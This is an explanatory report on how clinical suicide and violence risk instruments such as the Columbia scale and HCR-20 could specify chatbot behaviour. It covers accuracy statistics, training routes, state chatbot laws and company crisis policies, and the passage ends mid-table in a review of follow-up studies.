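# Clinical suicide and violence risk instruments as specifications for conversational AI

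## What risk instruments are and how a chatbot could be trained to follow them

A clinical risk instrument is a fixed set of questions or rated items that professionals use to grade a person's risk of suicide or violence. Nurses in emergency departments ask patients the questions on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). Forensic psychiatrists, who assess patients and offenders for courts and secure hospitals, use the HCR-20 to judge whether someone is likely to be violent. People also tell chatbots that they want to die or hurt someone, and lawmakers, test designers and AI developers have begun to borrow from these instruments to define how a chatbot should respond.

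Suppose a student revising for exams with a chatbot types, at two in the morning, "I'm so done with this week. I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up till it's over." Plenty of people who write this are only tired, but some are not, and the wording is very close to the first question on the Columbia scale. The chatbot could continue the revision, ask what the student means, ask directly about suicide, show a helpline number or pass the conversation to a human reviewer. To choose well, it has to judge correctly what the student is saying now, what reply would help, and perhaps what the student is likely to do. An instrument that is good at one of these judgments can be poor at another.

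### The Columbia scale

Researchers at Columbia, Pennsylvania and Pittsburgh designed the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) because hospitals and drug trials had no common terms for suicidal thoughts and acts. Earlier work had usually put passive thoughts, intent and behaviour on a single scale. The C-SSRS separates thoughts from acts and measures four things (Posner, Brown and colleagues, 2011).

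The severity of ideation (suicidal thinking) has five levels: a wish to be dead, non-specific thoughts of killing oneself, thoughts that include a method, some intent to act, and intent with a plan. The interviewer rates the intensity of the most severe thoughts on five items: how often they come, how long they last, how well the person can control them, what deters the person from acting, and the reasons for the thoughts. The interviewer sorts behaviour into five categories: an actual attempt, an interrupted attempt (something outside the person stops it), an aborted attempt (the person stops themselves), preparatory behaviour, and self-injury without any wish to die. The interviewer also grades the medical damage of any actual attempt from 0 to 5 or, if it caused none, the damage it could have done. The questions can cover a recent period or the worst point in the person's life.

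Most people who are assessed with the scale get a much shorter version, a screener with six yes-or-no questions about suicidal ideation and behaviour. According to a scoring guide from Montana's health department (DPHHS), triage generally uses only the highest level of ideation and whether there has been any suicidal behaviour. On the current form, *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, from the Columbia Lighthouse Project, the Columbia group that distributes the scale, everyone answers questions 1, 2 and 6, and only those who answer "yes" to question 2 are asked questions 3, 4 and 5. The result is low, moderate or high risk, depending on which questions got a "yes". The Lighthouse Project puts "score" in quotation marks because the answers are not added up.

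*Identifying and Managing Suicidality in Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*, a guide for clinicians, gives the usual colours for the risk levels, which are white for minimal, yellow for low, orange for moderate and red for high. Hospitals adjust these, and *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) describes the version at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The safety board there drew up its own groups and used green for patients who report nothing. The table sets Vanderbilt's colours beside the responses on a primary-care version of the form, the *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* with "triage points".

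| Question | What a "yes" records | Response on the primary-care form | Colour at Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wish to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up | Behavioural health referral | Yellow |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself, without method, intent or plan | Behavioural health referral | Yellow |
| 3 | Thoughts that include a method, without plan or intent | Consultation with a psychiatric nurse or social worker; consider safety precautions | Orange |
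| 4 | Some intent to act, without a specific plan | Consultation and safety precautions | Red |
| 5 | Intent, with a plan partly or fully worked out | Consultation and safety precautions | Red |
| 6 | An attempt, or steps towards one | Past three months: as for 4 and 5. Earlier: as for 3 | Past three months: red. Up to a year: orange. Earlier: yellow |

The two schemes match at the highest risk level but differ on a patient who made an attempt five years ago and reports nothing since. The primary-care form calls for a consultation, while Vanderbilt gives the patient the same colour as someone with a passing wish to be dead. Wilimitis and colleagues note that Vanderbilt's groups do not correspond directly to the scoring that Posner's team validated. So a developer who promises that a chatbot "follows the C-SSRS" has not specified which version, and the choice changes the result for some users.

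### The HCR-20, and who makes the final rating

The HCR-20 takes far more work. It is named for the three groups its 20 items fall into: historical, clinical and risk management. *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* lists the items in the current third version. The ten historical items cover the person's past: violence, other antisocial behaviour, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental disorder, personality disorder, trauma, violent attitudes, and response to treatment or supervision. The five clinical items cover the last six months: insight, violent thoughts or intent, symptoms of major mental disorder, instability, and response to treatment or supervision. The five risk management items cover the next six months: professional services and plans, living situation, personal support, response to treatment or supervision, and stress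 and coping.

Assessors rate every item twice on the official form, *Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013). One rating is for whether the factor is absent, partly present or present, and the other is for whether its relevance to the person is low, moderate or high. A factor can be present but irrelevant, as when a man's long record of unemployment has nothing to do with his violence. The assessor finishes with a summary rating of low, moderate or high risk. The instrument has no cut-off score for this rating, as *The Factor Structure and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist‐Short Version* points out.

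That missing cut-off separates two families of instrument. An actuarial instrument uses a fixed formula to turn item scores into a risk estimate. Its developers choose items that are statistically associated with the outcome, whether or not anyone can explain the association, and weight each one in advance. According to *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?*, the evaluator adds up the score and looks up the risk level in a table, with little room for professional input. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide works this way, and insurers price policies on much the same principle.

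The HCR-20 belongs to the other family, structured professional judgment, in which the items guide the assessor and the assessor makes the final rating. As Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014) describe in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, the assessor gathers the person's history, rates the items, and may add factors specific to the case. The assessor then develops a formulation, which explains how these factors combine to produce violence in this person, and scenarios that describe who might get hurt, over what period, how likely it is and how badly. The assessor rates the risk as low, medium or high only after these steps, and then uses the rating in a plan for managing the risk.

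Suppose two men have identical ratings on an instrument that has no item for housing, and both have only ever been violent when drunk. One now lives in supervised housing and has stopped drinking, and the other has just lost his place there. If the instrument is actuarial, its formula gives both the same result. An assessor using structured professional judgment can write a different scenario for each, although another assessor could disagree with those scenarios.

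Most research on the HCR-20 has studied summed item scores rather than this full procedure. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, a review of 206 papers, found that 92% of the studies of version 2 relied on scores that researchers got by adding up the items. None of 21 studies of version 3 examined scenario planning or management, two of the instrument's seven steps. A developer could therefore cite most of this literature in support of software that totals the items, but much less of it in support of software that does what the manual asks of a clinician.

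The C-SSRS screener falls between the families. Its rules determine a risk level from the answers without any judgment, but no formula converts the level into a probability, and the Lighthouse Project lets clinicians modify how they respond to that level.

### How to measure accuracy

Five measures recur in arguments about these instruments. One table is enough to define them, using invented numbers for a clinic that screens 1,000 patients and follows them for a year.

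| | Attempted suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group with the outcome (20 of 1,000, or 2%). Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the instrument flags (16 of 20, or 80%). Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag (882 of 980, or 90%). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or later have the outcome (16 of 114, or 14%). Although the instrument catches 80% of attempts, about six in seven of the people it flags are false positives.

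The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When an instrument only sorts people into flagged and unflagged, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.85 here.

Unlike AUC, PPV depends heavily on the base rate. *Risk Assessment Tools and Data-Driven Approaches for Predicting and Preventing Suicidal Behavior* (Velupillai, Hadlaczky and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an instrument with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, better than almost any existing instrument, used in a clinical population where 500 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. The paper gives the PPV as 5%, but these figures produce a PPV of about 4%.

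Vanderbilt's figures show the same gap in a working hospital. Records showed a suicide attempt within 30 days after 0.17% of 120,398 visits. The red group had a sensitivity of 53.7%, a specificity of 97.7% and an AUC of 0.757, but its PPV was only 3.8%. The PPV may be low partly because the researchers counted only attempts that appeared as diagnosis codes in the hospital's own records, and because a red rating prompted staff to intervene, which may have prevented some attempts. Even without these effects, the PPV would probably be too low to predict confidently what one patient will do.

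### Describing, predicting and responding

An instrument can describe a person's present state, predict what the person will do, or help someone choose a response. Evidence that it does one of these well is only weak evidence about the others, and people often call an instrument "validated" without saying which one the researchers tested.

The C-SSRS has its best results in classifying events that have already happened. When Posner and colleagues used it with 237 adults in psychiatric emergencies, it matched another history form on every actual suicide attempt in the patients' lives. The same interviewers filled in both forms, which may have inflated the agreement. But in a treatment study of 124 adolescents who had recently attempted suicide, the scale had 100% sensitivity and 96% specificity when compared with the judgments of an independent expert panel that had not seen the original classifications.

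In the same adolescents, however, each one-standard-deviation increase in the score for their worst lifetime suicidal thinking was associated with 45% higher odds of an attempt during the study (margin of error 7% to 98%). The association is real but far too weak to identify which adolescents would attempt suicide again, and it provides no evidence about people who have never made an attempt.

Other screeners can cause the same confusion. *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (Scudder, Rosin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions, a short set for young patients, had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.6% when compared with a longer questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. The short set therefore finds nearly the same patients as the longer questionnaire, but these figures don't show what those patients go on to do.

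Even the order of the levels only describes the severity of what a person reports. Intent with a plan (question 5) is plainly more serious to report than a wish to be dead (question 1). Yet when Wilimitis and colleagues fitted all the answers together to predict attempts within 30 days, a "yes" to question 1 multiplied the odds by 8.8 and a "yes" to question 5 by 2.4. This is probably because nearly everyone with a plan has also said "yes" to question 1, so that question separates people with any suicidal thoughts from people with none, and question 5 only adds to it. Still, the scale's developers did not define the five levels as evenly spaced steps of danger.

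The choice of response has the least support. The Columbia Lighthouse Project's *FAQ* leaves users to write their own next steps to suit their policies and resources, and says that doing so "does not invalidate the C-SSRS". This is true because the validation studies never tested the next steps. The FAQ's one firm rule is not to treat low or moderate risk like high risk. It says an outpatient referral is enough for patients at low or moderate risk, and that in the project's experience only 1 to 2% of people screened need more acute care. A chatbot that shows the same helpline box to a student who wishes the week were over and to a person with a suicide plan breaks this rule, even if it follows the scale's questions faithfully.

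The responses also assume that staff are on site. The Columbia Lighthouse Project gives one-to-one observation and a psychiatric consultation as examples of what a worrying answer might lead to, and the clinicians' guide on chronic fatigue adds that nobody should leave a high-risk patient alone. A chatbot cannot sit with anyone, so its nearest equivalents are staying in the conversation, urging the person to contact someone nearby, and escalation, meaning a stronger step such as human review, an alert to a contact or a call to emergency services. Even if the chatbot reads a message correctly, its response may not help. Finding out whether it does requires comparing people who got the response with people who did not.

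Violence instruments also make it harder to say whom the response is for. Roychowdhury and Adshead observe that the immediate aim of a violence assessment is not the welfare of the patient, who may lose liberty or privacy as a result, and they argue that clinicians should seek consent where they can. Someone who opens a chatbot to complain about a brother-in-law has not agreed to an assessment and probably does not know that one could be taking place.

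### Five routes into a chatbot

A specification is a statement of how an AI system should behave, which developers use to train, instruct or test it. The C-SSRS screener appeals to someone writing one because it is short and free, its branches read almost like code, and, according to the Lighthouse Project, anyone can use it without mental health training. The HCR-20 is less suitable. Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)* page describes it as a set of professional guidelines for use with people aged 18 and over, and most of its items require a history that a chatbot does not have and cannot check.

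A risk instrument can be introduced into a chatbot at five points, and applying question 1 of the screener to the student's message gives a different result at each.

The simplest method is the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. A developer might use it to instruct the model to ask directly about thoughts of suicide when a user expresses a wish to be dead, or to sleep and not wake up. The model processes this instruction together with the whole conversation, including "till it's over" and the two hours of chemistry, to determine whether it applies. In effect this is structured professional judgment, with a language model in the clinician's role. The developer can quickly rewrite the instruction if it works badly, but the model may apply it unevenly or stop following it in a long conversation.

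The decision can also be moved out of the chatbot to a separate classifier, a second and usually smaller model that reads each message and estimates the probability that it expresses, for example, a wish to be dead. Above a threshold, the surrounding software displays a helpline, hands the conversation to a more cautious model or queues it for human review. This makes question 1 close to an actuarial instrument, with a fixed rule and no discretion. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so more students who are only tired see the helpline. In a clinic, the patient answers question 1 directly, whereas the classifier infers a "yes" from an unprompted remark, and results from face-to-face interviews do not measure how often that inference is right.

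Earlier in the process, clinicians, paid annotators or another language model label thousands of messages "yes" or "no" on question 1. Developers can train the classifier on these labels, or use them to decide which example replies the chatbot should learn to imitate. Both uses depend on the labellers agreeing with one another. Posner's team pointed to earlier work showing that trained raters do agree on the C-SSRS, but *Initial Validity and Reliability Data on the Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale*, a letter in reply to their paper, called the published evidence on this "limited, inconsistent". Those raters could also ask follow-up questions, whereas someone labelling the student's message has to decide from one line of text. A model trained on such decisions learns the labellers' habits as well as the scale.

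The fourth route is a rubric, a list of scored criteria by which a person or a model grades a response, with the grade serving as a reward in training. The chatbot produces several replies to the student. A second language model, the LLM judge, scores each reply, adding points for noticing a possible wish to be dead and for asking about suicide in plain words, and deducting points for changing the subject. Training then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Question 1 does not define a good reply, so the rubric's author must add that definition. Training builds any mistake at this stage into the model's behavior, where it can't be deleted like a line in a prompt.

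The last step is the release test, a set of conversations that the developer runs before releasing a model to the public. In our example, the test might include the student's message and forty variants, some innocent and some not, with a pass mark for how often the model's reading matches that of a panel of clinicians. Such a test can measure recognition fairly directly, and the quality of replies as far as the clinicians know what a good reply is. It cannot measure prediction, because the student is invented and there is no later outcome to check. If the developer grades the test with the same rubric that supplied the reward in training, a high score mostly shows that the training worked, and the test will not reveal errors in the rubric.

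## Laws and company rules that call for clinical methods

Developers can take any or none of these five routes, but since January 2026 a California law has required some chatbot companies to use methods that sound clinical. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition covers more than apps that sell artificial friends. Legislative staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots too.

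SB 243 requires operators, meaning those who make a chatbot available to Californians, to have a protocol for keeping it from producing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and operators must publish its details. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and on their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. The reporting section also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law does not define the phrase or name an instrument that would satisfy it.

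The law doesn't make clear what the measurement is for. The annual reports count referrals, not users with suicidal thoughts, so no figure in them depends directly on measuring ideation. If the legislators meant the sentence requiring measurement to govern when a chatbot issues a referral, they put it in the wrong section. Operators must also report their protocols for prohibiting "a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". The legislators presumably wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, but read literally, the wording discourages the most obvious evidence-based method, the Columbia screener, which asks people whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves.

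### Similar wording in other states

Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counts eleven states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, typically with some duty to deal with expressions of self-harm. The standards differ from state to state. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares California's law with those of Oregon and Washington. The table adds Connecticut's SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

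| Law | In force from | Standard for detection | What the operator must detect or measure | Standard for the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | "Evidence-based methods" | Suicidal ideation | Referral to a crisis service |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | "Evidence-based methods" | Ideation or intent, for suicide or self-harm | Referral, then "clinical best practices and expertise" if the user continues |
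| Connecticut SB 5 | January 2027 | "Evidence-based methods" | Expressions "clearly indicating a risk" of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence | Referral, then a second referral consistent with "clinical best practices and expertise" |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | "Reasonable methods" | Expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders | Referral to appropriate crisis resources |

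Connecticut adds a phrase about clinical best practices to California's wording. When a chatbot first detects a risk, it must refer the user to mental health resources, including 988, the national crisis line. The clinical standard governs only how the chatbot makes a second referral if the user expresses the risk again. Oregon uses the same two phrases in the same order, but its second phrase covers "additional intervention". Gluck notes that Oregon doesn't define this term, so operators can't tell whether they have to do more than provide contact details.

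"Evidence-based" implies that someone has tested the method, while "clinical best practices and expertise" implies professional agreement. The latter standard is easier to meet, and an operator could plausibly do so by having psychologists write the second referral. It may also be more realistic for a response, because the researchers who validated the Columbia scale tested its questions but not the next steps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out that Connecticut defines neither phrase.

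The states also differ on what operators have to find. A user can express ideation or intent now, while a "risk of suicide" concerns what the user may do later. Connecticut's law probably still relies more on recognition than prediction, because it covers only expressions that clearly indicate a risk. The student who wants to sleep "till it's over" might therefore fall under the California and Oregon laws but not Connecticut's. Connecticut's law also covers imminent violence, but the HCR-20 would be little help there to a chatbot without access to the user's history.

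### The objection that no validated method exists

The Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, objects to the whole approach. Hanson argues in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that operators have to guess what regulators will accept. The Forum knows of no method for predicting a person's intent to attempt suicide that is accurate, scalable and generally validated outside clinical settings.

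The two candidates Hanson considers are software that searches what people write for warning signs and an app that sends people short surveys several times a day. Both rely on what people choose to report, and researchers disagree about which signals best predict suicide. Hanson also describes pilot studies in which language models responded well to explicit statements of intent but unreliably to vaguer ones. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, and the model treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis information. Each such miss also makes the operator's published count of referrals too low, while a false alarm may lead to an intrusive intervention for someone who was only frustrated.

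Hanson says that nobody can reliably predict intent to attempt suicide, but SB 243 requires operators to measure suicidal ideation, and clinicians have a reasonable instrument for that. The bigger problem is that results from interviews do not show how well software infers answers from unprompted messages. A chatbot that asked users the screener's questions directly would be much closer to what researchers have tested, though its operator's lawyers might not allow it.

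Hanson's privacy argument is harder to answer. To detect suicidal thoughts, operators have to analyse sensitive conversations and keep some of them, and Washington's My Health My Data Act protects conclusions that software draws about a person's mental state. Developers can comply with federal health privacy rules by removing 18 kinds of identifier from patients' records before training a detector on them, but this often removes some of the context that the model needs to learn. Some states also let people withdraw consent, and if many people who use chatbots for mental health support do so, the training data will leave out the users who matter most. Using an instrument solves none of these problems and may make the privacy problem worse, since a stored "red" rating reveals more about a person than a record that a helpline box appeared.

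### Adam's Law and the failed pause bill

Californian legislators considered two more bills in 2026 that went beyond measurement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, SB 1119, on 10 September. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who used ChatGPT and died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that OpenAI supported the law and that it will require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

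The statute is looser than that, according to the full text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, an operator must act if it determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided this does not risk serious harm to the child, or it can give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, in which case it need not tell a parent at that point. The duty to tell a parent becomes firmer if the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

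To decide that a threat is credible and imminent, an operator has to predict what one child will do in the near future, which is much harder than measuring ideation. The law provides no method for this and leaves SB 243's "evidence-based" sentence unchanged. It does add independent audits of operators' compliance, and it requires each operator to write a risk assessment that cites the public benchmarks it consulted. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is a regulated medical device designed to do so. Asking a child the Columbia questions isn't a diagnosis, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against it.

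The other bill, AB 1988, would have forced a pause in the conversation. Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced it in February 2026 with a 20-minute pause for users who repeated or escalated a "credible crisis expression". In April she replaced this with a stricter procedure. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026) describes the procedure and includes a staff recommendation to support the bill. After a first crisis expression, the chatbot would warn the user about the pause, encourage them to seek human support and display the 988 line. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop conversing until a human moderator had read the exchange in context, decided what to do and recorded the reasons. The operator's published policy could allow the moderator to end the pause, cancel the account or notify the authorities.

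The bill defined a credible crisis expression as a statement that, in context, reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Keywords alone would not be enough. The student's message would probably not qualify. Pellerin's drafts also differed on risk assessment. The February version banned chatbots from assessing a user's risk level. The April version kept a finding that chatbots are unsuitable for risk assessment, but it only stopped operators from telling users their risk level during the pause. An operator could still have assigned risk levels internally.

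Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a Californian provider, sponsored the bill, and the state's family physicians supported it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed only one opponent, a broadband and video trade association that thought the bill defined companion chatbots too broadly. The Assembly passed the bill in May, but it stalled in the Senate. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) lists three committee hearings in June, all cancelled at Pellerin's request, and gives no reason. The deadline for passing bills in that two-year session was 31 August, so AB 1988 has almost certainly lapsed.

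The bill's central idea was that a break interrupts rumination and makes people less impulsive. Its findings attribute this to crisis counselling research but cite no study. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, warns that a chatbot that cuts someone off in a crisis may in effect abandon them. The human review would have limited this danger only if moderators responded quickly, and the bill set no time limit for them.

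### What the companies publish

The laws leave the choice of method to operators. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six AI developers as of February 2026, and their summaries mention no clinical instrument for any of them. Several of the companies rely on clinical advice instead.

Anthropic runs a classifier for suicide and self-harm on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and shows a banner with crisis resources when the classifier detects either. The company also uses automated audits to check whether Claude goes along with a user's hopeless thoughts, and it partners with the International Association for Suicide Prevention for outside expertise. Google's policy for Gemini puts suicide and self-harm under "dangerous activities". If Google's system flags a prompt as very likely to concern either, Gemini redirects the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the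 conversation. The two companies differ over what should happen after detection, and an instrument that only graded the user's message would not show which approach is right.

OpenAI says it worked with over 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT detects and responds to distress. It also has a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries and an expert council on well-being. ChatGPT is supposed to acknowledge users' feelings, direct users to professional help and refuse to give instructions for self-harm. It may also offer grounding exercises, which draw a distressed person's attention back to their surroundings.

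Saltz and Leibowicz focus on general-purpose chatbots and leave Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, out of their comparison. In 2024, Character.AI announced that certain phrases about suicide or self-harm would bring up a message directing users to a crisis line, which is a simple form of detection. In October 2025, it said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18, which would remove the need to judge what those users mean.

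Some companies pass signs of an imminent threat to human reviewers. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that contacted the police over suicide or self-harm, or connected the user directly to human support. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring such cases to the police, to protect users' privacy, although it might refer threats against other people.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is roughly 1.2 million people a week. The estimate uses OpenAI's own categories, although "planning or intent" resembles questions 4 and 5 on the Columbia screener. It covers only what users wrote and is not a prediction of how many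 will attempt suicide. OpenAI warned that small changes in measurement can considerably shift figures for such rare conversations.

### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the most developed form of escalation in these documents. The company began to introduce the feature on 7 May 2026. It is optional and for adults only, while parents can already receive alerts about a linked teenager's account. It works as follows:

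1. The user nominates one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
2. The nominee receives an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept it. If the nominee declines, the user can choose someone else.
3. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that indicates "a serious safety concern". If they detect it, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
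4. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app notification. It mentions that self-harm came up, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so. It contains no chat details or transcripts.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

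This design is sensible in several ways. The user agrees to it in advance, which avoids assessing people who never consented. It also borrows one element of safety planning, deciding before a crisis whom to turn to. No message goes out on the classifier's decision alone. But OpenAI does not explain what counts as a serious safety concern. With the Columbia screener, a hospital can specify that a "yes" to question 4 triggers safety precautions and a "yes" to question 1 does not. Someone deciding whether to turn on Trusted Contact cannot find out whether a passing wish to be dead would be enough to alert their sister. OpenAI may well have a precise rule for its reviewers, and it might have good reasons to keep some of it private, but nobody outside the company can compare that rule with clinical practice.

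### The case for importing instruments

If each company writes its own rules, the yearly reports under SB 243 will be nearly useless for comparing companies. For example, two chatbots might each have a million Californian users. One refers everyone who expresses a wish to be dead and reports 20,000 referrals, while the other refers only those who show signs of intent and reports 2,000. The Office of Suicide Prevention will publish both figures, and readers may conclude that the first chatbot attracts more people in crisis, or that the second is failing them. If both operators sorted their referrals by the five levels of the Columbia scale, readers could at least see that the companies had used different thresholds, even if the scale predicted nothing. Saltz and Leibowicz value the scale for this reason, as a common language for severity.

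Shared definitions would also give auditors something to check. An auditor under Adam's Law could take a sample of conversations, have clinicians rate them on the scale without seeing the model's ratings, and count the disagreements. Auditing "a serious safety concern" is much harder if only the company knows what the phrase means. The auditor could then separately check whether the operator did what it had promised at each level. This would work only if operators specified which version of the scale they used and what steps they would take next, because hospitals already differ on both.

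The legal argument is the most likely to persuade a company. People injured by an operator's violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. An operator in court will want to show that its method was "evidence-based", and a published scale with validation studies supports that better than a list of phrases written by its own staff. This protection is limited, because the other side can point out that the studies tested interviews, not inferences from chat logs. A formal rating can also become evidence against the company if its system put a user at level 5 and the chatbot carried on as before. Connecticut operators face less risk of private suits over these duties, since only the state's attorney general can enforce them.

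Finally, an established instrument has a record of use. When a company writes its own rules, nobody knows at first how often they miss people at risk or raise false alarms, even if the rules suit chat better and clinicians advised on every line. Hospitals have used the Columbia screener long enough for researchers to compare patients' answers with what happened to them later, as they did at Vanderbilt. A developer who adopts the scale starts with those results, including the ones that show its weaknesses.

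## Follow-up studies of suicide risk instruments

To find out whether an instrument predicts suicide, researchers assess a group of people and record who later attempts or dies by suicide. They then compare the people the instrument flagged with those it did not. Because PPV depends on the base rate, it tends to be higher in studies of patients who have just harmed themselves than in studies of the general public, and higher over five years of follow-up than over a week.

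A few hundred patients can be enough for a study of suicide attempts, but researchers easily miss attempts that never reach a hospital. National registers record nearly all deaths, but suicide is so rare that a study of deaths needs many thousands of patients. Many researchers also set the cut-off for high risk at the score that worked best in their own data, which makes the instrument look a little better than it would elsewhere.

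A harder problem, as at Vanderbilt, is that staff see the ratings and act on them. Suppose an instrument flags 100 patients, ten of whom would attempt suicide without treatment. If treatment prevents five of those attempts, the PPV comes out at 5% instead of 10%, and the instrument looks worse because the treatment worked. Researchers can't withhold care to measure the true figure. Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022), in *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, studied a psychiatric emergency department in Stockholm where staff immediately admitted 51% of high-risk patients and 28% of low-risk patients to hospital. The study therefore compares two groups that both received treatment, but in unequal amounts.

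Treatment probably doesn't explain all of the poor results. In Stockholm, no cut-off on the scale of suicidal thoughts gave a PPV for suicide above 1.2%. Even if treatment had prevented nine in ten suicides among the flagged patients, the PPV without treatment would have been only about 12%.

### What the older reviews found

*Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* (Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 15 instruments at the request of a Swedish health agency. The reviewers excluded 14 of the 35 relevant studies because of a high risk of bias. None of the 15 instruments met the review's requirement of a sensitivity above 80% and a specificity above 50%, limits that the reviewers themselves called lenient.

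Several instruments had high sensitivity but low specificity, or the reverse. The Manchester Self-Harm Rule flags any patient who has at least one of four risk factors. It flagged 97% of the patients who later attempted suicide, but its specificity was 20%, so it also flagged four in five of those who did not. SAD PERSONS, a checklist widely used in hospitals, had a specificity of 97% but a sensitivity of 15%, so it missed 85% of the patients who later attempted suicide.

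Two other instruments came close to the benchmark, which required a sensitivity above 80%. A scale of suicidal thoughts at their worst point and the single suicide question in the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, each had a sensitivity for suicide of exactly 80%, with specificities of 78% and 70%. The studies contained so few deaths (30 and 46) that the true sensitivity could have been anywhere from the sixties to about 90%. Runeson and colleagues judged both sensitivities "probably too low". The overall result, that none of the 15 instruments met the benchmark, therefore combines clear failures, near misses and instruments that nobody had tested properly. The Columbia scale was in the last group. Its only acceptable study was the one of 124 adolescents that Posner's team had used, which the reviewers thought too small to assess.

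*Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) looked only at deaths. It pooled 37 studies from over 40 years, covering about 315,000 patients, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. Some of the studies tested existing scales, and others derived new sets of risk factors from their own data. Over an average of about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The high-risk label therefore identified a group with a higher rate of suicide, but a PPV of 5.5% over five years is only about 1% a year.

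Sensitivity was 56%, so almost half of the suicides occurred among patients in the lower-risk groups. This happened because those groups contained many more patients, although each was at less risk. At this sensitivity, a service that reserves its best care for the high-risk group would not provide it to almost half of the patients who die by suicide.

Contrary to what Large and colleagues had expected, studies published since 2000 separated the two groups no better than earlier ones. Adding more risk factors to the high-risk category did not help either. Results varied so much between studies that the researchers warned against generalising from the average. They also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. None of the studies measured suicides over less than a month, the period that matters most when deciding whether to raise an immediate alert.

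### The Columbia scale's own record

Researchers have since tested the Columbia scale much more thoroughly. The first meta-analysis of its predictions appeared in 2025 and covered 28 follow-up studies published up to February 2024. It combined the results of the 27 that were similar enough. Most of the studies came from the United States, about half involved adolescents and young adults, and most of the first assessments took place in psychiatric emergency services.

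The results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so a ratio of 1 means that the answer does not help predict the outcome.

| Answer on the Columbia scale | Studies | Odds ratio for a later non-fatal attempt | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any past suicidal behaviour | 8 | 3.14 | 1.86 to 5.31 |
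| A past suicide attempt | 13 | 2.78 | 1.82 to 4.24 |
| Any suicidal thoughts | 4 | 3.20 | 1.27 to 8.06 |
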